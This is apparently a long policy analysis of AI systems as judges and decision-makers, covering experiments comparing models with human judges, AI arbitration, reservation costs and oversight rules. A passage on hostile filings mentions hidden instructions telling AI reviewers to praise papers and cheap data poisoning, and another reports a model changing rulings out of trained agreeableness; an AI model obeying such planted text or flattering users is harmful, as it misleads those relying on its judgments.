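The best-known experiment was first run without AI. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real war-crimes case from an international tribunal. Each judge read one of four versions of the file. The versions differed in whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and in whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision or went against it.

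The precedent had no detectable effect on how often judges upheld the decision, but the rate differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and didn't mention the defendant's character. The sample was small, with 31 judges by the later count, so a modest effect of the precedent could easily have gone undetected. If the 45 percent means percentage points, the gap between the defendants amounts to about seven judges.

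Spamann and Klöhn (2024) report in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* that 91 students from elite American law schools, deciding the same case, followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran then gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which decided as the students had. They tried to make it behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to take sympathy into account. Its responses mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

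### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

The second experiment concerned choice of law, the question of which state's law applies when a case has links to several. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious car accident case. Half of the versions were set in a Wyoming court, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened, a fixed rule. The others were set in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, a looser standard. The accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and either the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

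The choice mattered because it could determine whether a cap on damages applied. In a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann report that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require the cap. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the outcome. In a later summary, they report that the judges leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs and were less predictable than expected, even under the clear rule.

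Posner and Saran gave this case to newer models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result in every condition, though some other models didn't. This is the best evidence so far that AI can outperform judges at part of their work. But it is only one case, and the models' training data may have included discussion of the original study, which was public. Correctness is also a weaker measure under the South Dakota standard, because a judge who departs from the obvious reading may be using the discretion the standard allows.

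| Case | Who decided | Did the law affect the result? | Did sympathy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| War-crimes appeal | 31 federal judges | No detectable effect | Yes |
| War-crimes appeal | 91 law students | Yes | No |
| War-crimes appeal | GPT-4o | Yes | No |
| Car accident | 61 federal judges | Weakly, if at all | No |
| Car accident | GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | Yes, in every condition | No |

Judges followed their sympathies only in the war-crimes appeal, although people often summarise these experiments as showing that judges generally do so and that AI follows the law.

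### Is the rule-follower the better judge?

Posner and Saran don't think AI systems judge cases better than judges. Hardly anyone would call law students better judges than experienced federal judges, so a model that decides like a student may lack something judges learn on the job. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran 2025), a blog post that Claude drafted from their paper, suggests that AI could help where strict rule application is desirable, but the two professors inserted a remark that they doubt there are many such cases.

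In an April 2026 lecture reported by UChicago News, Posner described three obstacles to AI judges. First, the reasons a model writes may not be what produced its decision. Second, judges work within a hierarchy of courts and respond to political and social pressures that would be hard to reproduce. Third, models learn from published opinions, which give the official account of how judges decide, not the true one.

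The comparison with students is weaker than it looks, because ignoring a defendant's likeable character isn't necessarily a fault, even if students lack many things that judges have. Posner's first obstacle also applies to the human judges he uses as a benchmark. The judges in the war-crimes experiment apparently responded to the defendant and then wrote opinions about precedent. If their sympathy was wise, they could have defended it openly. Because they didn't, the losing side had no chance to answer the consideration that may have decided the appeal.

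A larger study gives better support to Posner's worry. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. Humans balanced the rule against the justice of the particular case, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider the litigants' situation or to predict what a judge would do, but they were still far more rigid than people.

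That is a defect, since legislators write rules expecting someone to notice when a rule produces a bad result. It may not last. *JusticeAxis*, an October 2026 benchmark, tests whether a model's judgment is closest to a correct one, an overly rigid one or one based on ungrounded discretion. Gemini 3.8 Flash came closest to the correct judgment in 91% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 84%. Claude's errors were rigid three times as often as they were ungrounded, while those of Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, were more often ungrounded than rigid. Gemini and Claude did worse on sentencing, getting 74% and 68% right. The benchmark's designers decided which judgments counted as correct.

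### Closer to the average

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude models with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average. The article acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argues that because the models' sentences were closer to the average than the judges' own, they must also be closer to any plausible correct sentence.

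A program can be closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves are and still be less accurate. Suppose five judges give sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years for the same case. The average is 6 years, and the judges are 2.4 years away from it on average. A program that always answers 7 is only 1 year away, so it looks much better. But if the right sentence is 4 years, because judges in general punish too harshly, the program is wrong by 3 years and the judges by 2.8 on average.

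The study does show that a defendant's sentence would depend less on who happened to decide it. This matters a lot to defendants, as the earlier example of American asylum judges illustrates. But a mistake in the average would affect every defendant.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) finds a similar pattern with vaguer legal standards. Across 25 questions about what is reasonable, models' answers track people's fairly well but vary far less. Twelve copies of a model would probably disagree much less about what a reasonable driver would do than twelve jurors, who have to argue out their differences.

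### Close cases and the toss of a coin

On hard questions, models have been less consistent. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) summarised 500 US federal appeals in which one judge dissented, using about 665 words for each. They then asked each of three models 20 times, in identical words, which side should win. Claude 3.5 gave different winners for the same appeal in 10.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 43% and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4%. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers found no unsound analysis, and the models had weighed the arguments differently each time.

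The models agreed with the real court in 46% to 54% of cases, about the rate expected by chance. Low agreement is unsurprising because the judges themselves had split and the models worked from short summaries, which leave out most of the record. Yet any two models agreed with each other in 70% to 79% of cases. Either the summaries favoured one side or the models share habits of reasoning that judges don't have.

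Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall that Virginia's supreme court removed a judge for settling a custody case by tossing a coin. Posner still prefers a human for the closest cases, and explained in his lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A court that used a model could run it 21 times and publish the split, so the parties could see how close the case was. Litigants cannot rerun a judge this way. But repetition removes only random variation, so it would not correct a model that leans the same way every time for a bad reason.

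The order of the arguments can change an AI system's ruling. Suttle and Lillis tested this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), using 15 cases built from split appeals in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 judge set-ups, which included the same models on different reasoning settings, picked a winner. Swapping the order of the parties changed between 11% and 58% of results, depending on the set-up. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the range was 11% to 18%. Three set-ups significantly favoured the party presented first, and five favoured the party presented second.

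*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT models judge simplified criminal cases differently depending on whether incriminating or exonerating evidence comes first. The order swayed GPT-4o and, less strongly, GPT-5.2, and careful prompting didn't reliably fix this. Judges and other legal professionals show similar biases, so the finding is not a reason to prefer judges, but it is a reason not to assume that software is neutral.

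Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Not ready for the bench* that AI models' interpretations of legal text changed with the format of the question and often differed from people's.

### Better lawyers and hostile filings

A good judge has to be open to argument without simply ruling for whoever argues best. Suttle and Lillis measured how much the choice of advocate affects the outcome by assigning advocates to sides at random and counting how often each won. They divided the difference between two advocates' wins by twice the number of trials. If one wins 75 trials out of 100, the result is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25. If the choice of advocate makes no difference, the result is 0.

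Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won an average of 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge model. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and over 90% of the time. A litigant with better software would have had an advantage, though a litigant with a better barrister has one before human judges too. Suttle and Lillis didn't test human judges, so it isn't clear from their figures whether AI or human judges are swayed more by the better advocate.

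A low persuadability score can also mislead. GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting seemed the hardest to persuade, but swapping the parties changed 58% of its results, so its choices were close to random. With a generous reasoning budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 11% of the time after reading an argument for the other side only, but 55% of the time if the prompt also contained its own earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to training that rewards agreeing with users. In a real court, this would help losing parties who ask the judge to reconsider.

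These were honest arguments, but a filing could also contain hidden text addressed to the software. In 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found scientific papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them. Someone could also tamper with a model's training data, which would cost less than bribing a judge and carry a much lower risk of prison. A speaker at an event covered by Harvard Law School cited research by Google scientists suggesting that spending $60 on expired web domains could be enough to plant a false fact in a model.

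Fluent writing makes such failures harder to spot. In 2025 examiners for Poland's public procurement appeal body marked models' answers to its entrance exam. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports 72% factual accuracy but less than 40% for legal reasoning. One comment was that an answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". When a second model marked the answers, its grades differed substantially from the examiners'. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) similarly calls AI legal interpretation "Potemkin", meaning an attractive facade with nothing behind it. The Polish examiners did notice the faults behind the fluent writing, which partly supports Volokh's idea of letting experts grade the opinions, provided the experts have time to read them.

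### Does it feel fair?

People may want a human judge even if the software is more accurate. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked people to rate the fairness of proceedings before a human or an AI judge. Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer. The gap shrank, and in some comparisons disappeared, when the AI judge gave the litigant a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret.

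The gap came mostly from doubts about accuracy and thoroughness, and less from a feeling that a machine couldn't understand the litigant. If that is right, evidence that AI judges perform well might win over much of the public, which would trouble anyone who defends human judges on grounds of dignity. But the participants were rating a case on paper, and people who have just lost custody of their children because of an AI judge's ruling might feel differently.

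The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kenya Survey* describes a nationally representative survey experiment in Kenya, which found that people saw an AI clerk's influence on a case as no less legitimate than a human clerk's. That is a milder question than whether people would accept an AI judge, because a human judge was still there. Both results suggest only that people might accept AI judges, not that AI judges would be fair.

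### The work nobody has measured

In nearly all these experiments, the model receives a short written file in which somebody has already settled the facts. Finding the facts is most of the work in an ordinary trial. No model in these experiments has to watch a witness change her story, decide which of two people is lying, or notice that someone hasn't understood a question. Nor does any model have to run a hearing, calm an angry parent or push the parties towards a settlement.

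AI's ability to develop the law is just as untested. When a judge departs from precedent, other courts may follow, distinguish or reject her ruling over the following decades. An experiment that scores one decision at a time can't capture this, and measures based on past outcomes would count the departure as an error.

Comparisons with real judges are also scarce. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that we can plausibly learn about real courts only from fairly realistic experiments, particularly those with real judges. In the tests of close appeals, no judges answered the same questions. A court could get much better evidence by running a model on live cases, sealing the model's decisions until the judge has ruled, and having experts compare the two decisions without knowing which was the judge's.

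Private arbitration may supply evidence sooner, since AI could start deciding private disputes before it decides court cases. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform, and Posner drew attention to such services in his lecture. But the parties will have agreed to the procedure, so their satisfaction would be weak evidence about defendants who have no choice.

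## Will reservations last if AI decides better?

No experiment has yet shown an AI system deciding live court cases better than judges. But software already compares an income with a limit more reliably than a tired official does, and it may become better than people at harder public decisions. Even then, a reservation will last until legislators repeal it or the people it binds find a way around it. Both become more likely as the reservation's disadvantages grow.

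### What a reservation costs

The yearly cost of keeping a person in charge is the number of decisions multiplied by what the person adds to the cost of each one:

cost = N × [(h − m) × L + (p − s)]

N is the number of decisions made each year, and L is the average harm from a wrong one. People get a share h of decisions wrong, and software gets a share m wrong. Each decision costs p when a person makes it and s when software does. All the numbers in this table are invented.

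| | Benefit claims | Nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year (N) | 1,000,000 | 0.1, or one serious alarm a decade |
| Human error rate (h) | 8% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Machine error rate (m) | 5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Harm from one error (L) | £1,500 | 100 million deaths |
| Extra expense of a person (p − s) | £55 | Negligible |
| Yearly cost of the reservation | £100 million | 5,000 expected deaths |

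For each benefit claim, the official's extra errors cost an average of £45 (3% of £1,500), and her time costs another £55. Over a year, officials would make 30,000 more wrong decisions than the software.

The agency pays the £55 from its own budget, while claimants bear most of the £45. If the software were worse than the officials and got 13% of claims wrong, the public as a whole would gain £20 million a year from the reservation, but the agency would still save £55 million by dropping it. Reservations in high-volume work are therefore under pressure even where machines decide worse, and Robodebt fits that pattern.

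An agency could also ask for a narrower reservation. If the software would refuse 20% of claims and only those had to go to an official, the cost would fall to about £20 million, and officials would still decide the cases where a mistake does the most harm. I expect more reservations to shrink this way than to disappear.

Though the expense hardly matters for nuclear launch, one error does so much harm that the formula still gives an enormous figure. But that figure is worthless as a guide. If the machine went wrong once in 500 alarms instead of once in 2,000, keeping a human in charge would save an expected 10,000 lives a year instead of losing 5,000. A government would need tens of thousands of serious alarms to learn which rate was right, which would take hundreds of thousands of years at one alarm a decade. By contrast, a benefits office could detect the gap between 8% and 5% by having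 experts recheck roughly 1,000 decisions of each kind.

The formula ignores every reason for a reservation that doesn't depend on performance, such as a defendant's dignity or the leverage officials have while the state needs them. It also treats errors as separate events, but a software flaw keeps causing errors until somebody finds it. It assumes N stays fixed, but instant decisions would attract more claims, and other software would write some of them. Finally, it compares a person alone with a machine alone, although most offices will have people working with software.

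### Rivals and lawsuits

A rival can make a reservation harder to keep even if the software never improves. An army that requires a person to approve each strike loses little as long as its enemy does the same. If the enemy's drones start choosing targets in seconds, or its jammers cut the radio link needed for approval, the army may lose battles because of the rule. Both sides in Ukraine already use drones on which an operator picks the target and software steers the last stretch after the link fails. Public authorities face much weaker rivalry, since people can't take their housing benefit claims to another country's ministry.

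Lawsuits can push in the same direction. In 1928 two tugs without working radio receivers missed a storm warning and lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the tugs' owner liable, although most tug owners didn't supply radios either. By the same logic, a hospital that ignored clearly better diagnostic software could be negligent. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argued in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that malpractice law could eventually push doctors out of some diagnoses, and proposed changing the law to keep them involved.

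California has since addressed this in medicine with AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. A legislature can therefore remove much of the pressure that liability creates. American judges hardly feel that pressure because they are immune from suits over their rulings.

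### The AI Arbitrator

People willing to accept a machine's decision can use private arbitration instead of going to court. Both sides agree to let a neutral third party decide, and the courts enforce the result. The American Arbitration Association, a large provider, launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025, starting with two-party construction disputes that could be settled on documents alone.

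The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a process that both sides must opt into. They submit their documents and correct the software's summaries. The software then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. The parties never see the draft, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed. The tool now handles commercial disputes too.

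This forum still reserves the decision for humans. A person must issue every award, even if both parties want a machine's ruling. The association seems to think customers insist on this. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) quotes it as saying that "no one is going to trust" a system that answers two seconds after someone presses a button.

Early take-up was poor. *SB 574* (2026), by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a January report in which the association's chief executive, Bridget McCormack, said requests to use the tool had flooded in. But according to Quinn Emanuel, it had produced no awards by March, partly because both sides had to agree. That month, Simson (2026) reported in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* that many lawyers were reluctant to go first. Many requests could still lead to no awards, because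 one side's interest isn't enough and a party that benefits from delay has good reason to refuse.

The American Arbitration Association advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. Before the launch, its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave similar figures and attributed them to early testing. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the association also said cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a cut of 40–50%. These figures don't measure whether the awards are better.

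A Canadian provider gives its software a larger role. ADR Chambers (2026) says its aiADR platform finds the facts and reaches a decision in small disputes, and that a human arbitrator then confirms the reasoning is sound.

Courts and legislators have started to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to AI. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) reports that the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award because the arbitrator had improperly delegated the decision to AI. In September 2026 California passed SB 574, which from January 2027 forbids arbitrators to "delegate any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. An article in the Daily Journal argued that an earlier version would make the AI Arbitrator "virtually unusable" in the state. The final law dropped several of that version's restrictions but kept the ban on delegation,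 so its effect depends largely on whether drafting an award is part of deciding.

The ban may not survive a challenge. David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, told Bloomberg Government that a categorical state ban on AI could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, which limits how far states can interfere with arbitration. Amy Schmitz of Ohio State University doubted that courts would enforce an award under that act if no human had signed off on it. Companies can also choose to arbitrate outside California.

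The association expects to eventually extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes, where agreement often comes from a contract clause that the customer or worker never negotiated. An employer could then take its whole workforce's disputes out of the human forum, which is a much greater threat to reservations than two builders choosing the tool because they both want a quick answer.

### Losing the skill to decide

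People who rely on software may get worse at the work, which would make the reservation more expensive. If officials' error rate in the benefits example rose from 8% to 10%, the reservation would cost another £30 million a year.

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from Polish doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021 and then used it on some dates and not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence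 interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The 19 doctors had an average of about 28 years' experience, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. But patients in the second period were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. She also points out that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Doctors found the most dangerous kind of adenoma as often as before.

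The number of examinations also rose, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Perhaps the doctors had come to expect the software to point things out and looked less carefully without it. That would still be a problem, but easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

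Judges and benefits officials might not respond as these doctors did, but the risk is plausible. A reservation would lose much of its value if the people making the decisions could no longer tell when the software was wrong.

### Why reservations might last anyway

People keep some human roles without believing that humans perform them best. Few people defend elections by showing that voters choose the most competent candidate. Computers have beaten the world's best chess players since the 1990s, but the world championship is still between humans because people value the contest itself. Wimbledon, by contrast, replaced its line judges with electronic calls in 2025. Few spectators came to watch the line judges, and whether a ball was out has a correct answer.

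Juries resemble the chess players in some ways and the line judges in others. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in more than 3,500 criminal trials how they would have decided. The judges agreed with the jury in a little over three quarters of cases. Nobody could say who was right when they disagreed, and the finding didn't lead the United States to abolish juries.

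In practice, though, juries decide fewer cases than they used to. Only about 2% of American federal criminal defendants go to trial, because most plead guilty, usually after a bargain with prosecutors. In December 2025 the British government announced plans to end jury trials in England and Wales for many cases likely to bring a sentence of three years or less, as the Crown Court had a backlog of nearly 80,000 cases. These changes show that heavy caseloads can erode a human role that people value for its own sake, even without AI.

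Mutual restraint can also preserve a reservation, most reliably when a state would keep to it even if its rival cheated. The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it, partly because officials thought the weapons had little military use. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning them and then ran a large secret programme, and the treaty had no inspections that could have exposed it.

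Automated nuclear launch looks more like the American decision, because the danger of false alarms gives a secure nuclear power reason to refrain whatever its rivals do. Autonomous drones look more like the Soviet case, because an army may gain from them if its enemy holds back and may need them if its enemy doesn't. A promise to keep humans in charge of them would therefore need inspections, which would face the same obstacles as inspections of nuclear command.

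### What happened in 2025 and 2026

| Rule or policy | Direction | Apparent pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's 2025 data act: automated decisions generally allowed, with safeguards | Loosened | Expense |
| US targeting doctrine: a future in which AI starts actions and people monitor | Loosened | Military rivalry |
| US nuclear framework: apparently rescinded with other Biden guidance | Loosened | Change of president |
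| UN resolution 80/23: human control of nuclear command | Reaffirmed, without binding force | Shared fear of accidents |
| Italy's 2025 law: AI may only support public officials | Tightened | No obvious opposition |
| Illinois: no AI therapists | Tightened | A professional association |
| California: no firing by AI alone | Tightened | Unions, against business opposition |
| California: no delegation by arbitrators | Tightened | Errors by lawyers and judges using AI |

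According to the case against reservations, they would loosen where there are many decisions or strong rivals, and this is roughly what happened. The European Commission's proposal to ease Article 22 also fits this pattern. But none of the loosening seems to have followed evidence that AI decides better. The British government promoted its act mainly as a way to boost growth and save public servants' time.

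Most of the tightened rules changed little in practice, because few public bodies were trying to replace judges or officials with software. The Californian laws are a better test of whether reservations will last, because organised opponents had something to lose. California's chamber of commerce led the campaign against the law on firing, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026), and the American Arbitration Association opposed SB 574 unless legislators amended it, but both bills passed.

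According to PYMNTS, the firing law also requires a manager to support an AI-driven dismissal with other evidence, such as performance reviews, rather than just sign it. So reservations can survive opposition from business, at least while the public distrusts AI, but they haven't yet been tested against clear proof that software does the job better.

### Fixing, reviewing or moving the line

A permanent limit makes sense when the reason for reserving a decision for humans doesn't depend on how well AI performs. China's rule that AI may not replace judges, however far the technology advances, is a permanent limit, and so is the Red Cross proposal that no autonomous weapon should target people. But if the real reason is fear of errors, a permanent limit forces people to accept more errors than necessary once AI decides better than humans. Officials may then keep the rule on paper but quietly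 follow the software.

Periodic review lets legislators correct such mistakes, but only if someone carries it out. The June version of SB 574 required California's judges to disclose when they had relied on generative AI. A July amendment instead required the Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, to review its standard on judges' use of AI every two years. The bill that passed kept the review but set no deadline, according to Mondaq's *California SB 574 Would Bar Attorneys From Delegating The Practice Of Law* (2026). Reviews can also serve whoever is in power. The annual review Trump ordered for the Pentagon's directive could loosen it every year.

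Volokh's blind contest would allow fewer decisions to be reserved for humans as AI systems are shown to be capable. This is the fairest approach for benefit claims with clear rules, where an office could require the software to beat its officials on audited cases, including cases from people with unusual circumstances. It works poorly for nuclear launch, where no such test is possible, and for prison sentences, where experts disagree about the right answer. The American Arbitration Association has widened its tool's scope, although none of the results it advertises concern the quality of awards. An institution that sells the software shouldn't also decide when the software has passed.

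If agencies hand more decisions to software as it improves, they must also be able to return those decisions to humans. An agency that dismisses its caseworkers after the software passes a test will have nobody to take over if the software later fails. It should therefore keep enough officials deciding real cases to restart the old system, even though this uses up part of the savings.

### Which reservations look durable

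The last column of this table is a rough judgement of the chance that, in 2036, a person will still formally make the decision in most countries where one does today. The figures are not calculated.

| Domain | Volume | Time available | Can anyone check the result? | Rivalry | Main grounds | Chance in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting and lawmaking | High for votes, low for laws | Weeks or more | No | Weak | Performance-independent | 95% |
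| Nuclear launch order | Almost none | Minutes | No | Strong, but restraint pays | Mostly errors | 90% |
| Criminal verdicts and prison sentences | Medium | Weeks | Rarely | Weak | Performance-independent | 90% |
| Bail | High | Minutes | Partly | Weak | Mixed | 85% |
| Official acts with discretion | High | Days or weeks | Partly | Weak | Mixed | 65% |
| Small civil claims | High | Months | Partly | Private forums | Mixed | 55% |
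| Choosing individual targets in war | High in wartime | Seconds to hours | Poorly | Strong | Mixed | 35% |
| Benefit claims and fines under fixed rules | Very high | Days | Yes | Weak, but large savings | Mostly errors | 20% |

Voting looks safest because there is no correct vote for software to find, and the people who could change the rule owe their positions to human voters. Confidence about criminal courts is also fairly high, since judges interpret the constitutions that protect them. The nuclear estimate covers only the order to launch. Software is much more likely to take over parts of warning and assessment, where governments have promised less.

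The figure for targeting is the least certain. A major war between well-equipped armies could end human approval of each strike within months, while a treaty could preserve it for longer. Whether humans keep deciding small claims depends mostly on courts clearing their backlogs, since long waits make a human decision seem less worth protecting.

These estimates concern only who formally decides. A judge who signs whatever the software drafts would still count as the decision-maker, so the chance that people really make the decisions is lower in every row, and probably much lower for bail and small claims. Kulveit and his co-authors worry about this kind of gradual loss.

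## Which rules make sure a human really decides?

A law that names a person as the decision-maker can also regulate what the software shows her and when, how many cases she handles, and how others find out whether she checks them. Most of the evidence on such measures comes from laboratories, aviation and medicine, since few public authorities seem to have tested them on their own staff.

### What Article 14 leaves open

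Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mostly regulates the product. Providers must build oversight measures into a high-risk system or tell the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which measures to take. In the European Commission's consolidated text, these measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", support them, follow the provider's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff. Neither article limits how many cases an overseer handles, sets a minimum time for each, or requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches. A housing office could give one trained caseworker 400 files a day and claim to comply, unless a court held that "necessary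 support" includes enough time.

The awareness of automation bias that Article 14 calls for prevents only some errors. In a flight-simulator experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, training about the bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice but no less likely to miss problems that the software didn't flag.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) criticised the Act's 2021 draft for splitting duties between providers and users, which left nobody responsible for how well the person and the software worked together. The final Act added a duty to assign trained overseers, but still doesn't mention workload or fatigue. Crootof and her co-authors prefer the American rules for automatic train control. Designers must keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time and put urgent information in the centre of the operator's view.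 They must also record their assumptions about human performance so that someone can later compare them with experience. A benefits office could do the same by recording what share of errors it expects caseworkers to catch, then testing whether they catch that many.

### Hiding or delaying the recommendation

The simplest way to stop people deferring to a recommendation is to ban such recommendations. India's draft court rules would do this for risk scores. Since 1978, French law has forbidden courts to base a judgment of someone's behaviour on automated profiling of their personality. Such bans also deprive judges of good advice. That loss would have mattered little in Dane County, where seeing the score didn't make decisions more accurate, but it would matter more with better software.

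A milder rule lets software present information but not recommend an outcome. Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina tested this in experiments on nutrition choices, published in 2022. People chose better with an explanation than without help, whether or not it came with a recommendation, but they learned only when they saw the explanation alone. In a public office, though, an explanation can amount to a recommendation. A summary that lists a tenant's missed payments but leaves out her illness can push the caseworker toward refusal.

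A rule can also require the person to record her own decision before she sees the software's. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Gajos tested ways to make people think before relying on an AI's advice. The 199 participants chose ingredients for healthier meals, and the AI's advice was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before seeing the advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. These groups accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw advice and an explanation immediately, though they still accepted some of it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an office that lets its staff choose the design will probably get a less effective one.

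Deciding first also makes people less likely to accept good advice. In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, those who recorded their own reading of an X-ray first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and they took no longer to do the task. The rule should therefore improve decisions where people judge better than the software and may worsen them where they don't.

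The rule is also useful even where the software is better, because the recorded first answers show how often the person would have agreed with the software anyway. The Polish and Spanish figures lack this comparison. An office could get it by applying the rule to a random 5% of cases.

### Letting software approve but not refuse

Under an asymmetric rule, software may grant a claim or pass it to an official, but may not refuse it. People with clear claims get quick answers, but the public pays for claims granted by mistake. Nobody will complain about those mistakes, so the office needs to check a random sample of approvals.

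The queue also influences the official, because she knows the software didn't approve anything in it. Michigan's unemployment agency shows how little human review of such a queue can achieve. Its MIDAS system accused people of benefit fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many never checked, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who didn't reply. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, against 44% of those that a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed, so review may not explain the whole gap. But if 44% of the reviewed accusations were still wrong, the reviewers can't have checked them well. Mixing some clearly valid claims into the queue would give officials a reason not to treat every file as suspect.

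Asymmetric rules suit benefits that everyone who qualifies must receive, but they work badly when there isn't enough for everyone, as when 50 people apply for ten flats. *AllotNet* adopts such a rule for humanitarian aid and discusses Togo's Novissi programme, which used mobile-phone data to rank households for cash payments. In a rural evaluation, the programme missed 53% of eligible households. A household near the bottom of such a ranking gets nothing, even if the software never formally rejects it.

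### Caseloads and second reviewers

American law already limits the workload of some people who do repetitive checking. After newspapers reported in the 1980s that overworked laboratory staff were missing cancers in cervical smears, Congress tightened the rules. Technicians may now examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and laboratories must re-examine at least 10% of the slides judged normal. The limit is easy to enforce because inspectors can count slides.

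A minimum time per case is easier to evade, because a file can stay open while the caseworker does something else. It is also expensive. In the earlier housing example, raising the time per case from 5 to 15 minutes would add about 1,670 hours a year, roughly the work of one full-time caseworker. No experiment seems to have established the right minimum for decisions of this kind, so an office would have to set one and check how many errors its staff catch.

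Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each misses 20% of errors independently, both will miss 4%. If they look at the same misleading screen, they may both miss the same 20%. Skitka's 2000 experiment also found that two-person crews were no better than people working alone at noticing what the software missed or at rejecting its wrong advice. Article 14 sensibly requires two people to verify a biometric match "separately". An office that took this seriously would hide each person's answer from the other.

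Software can also determine which cases get the second reviewer. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 80,000 women, two radiologists read every mammogram in the comparison group, as is usual. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and those scoring 10 went to two radiologists while the rest went to one. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in this group, yet found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the comparison group. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports using software to allocate human attention but not to replace people.

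### Planted errors

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in images resembling X-rayed baggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airports show screeners fake weapon images partly for this reason.

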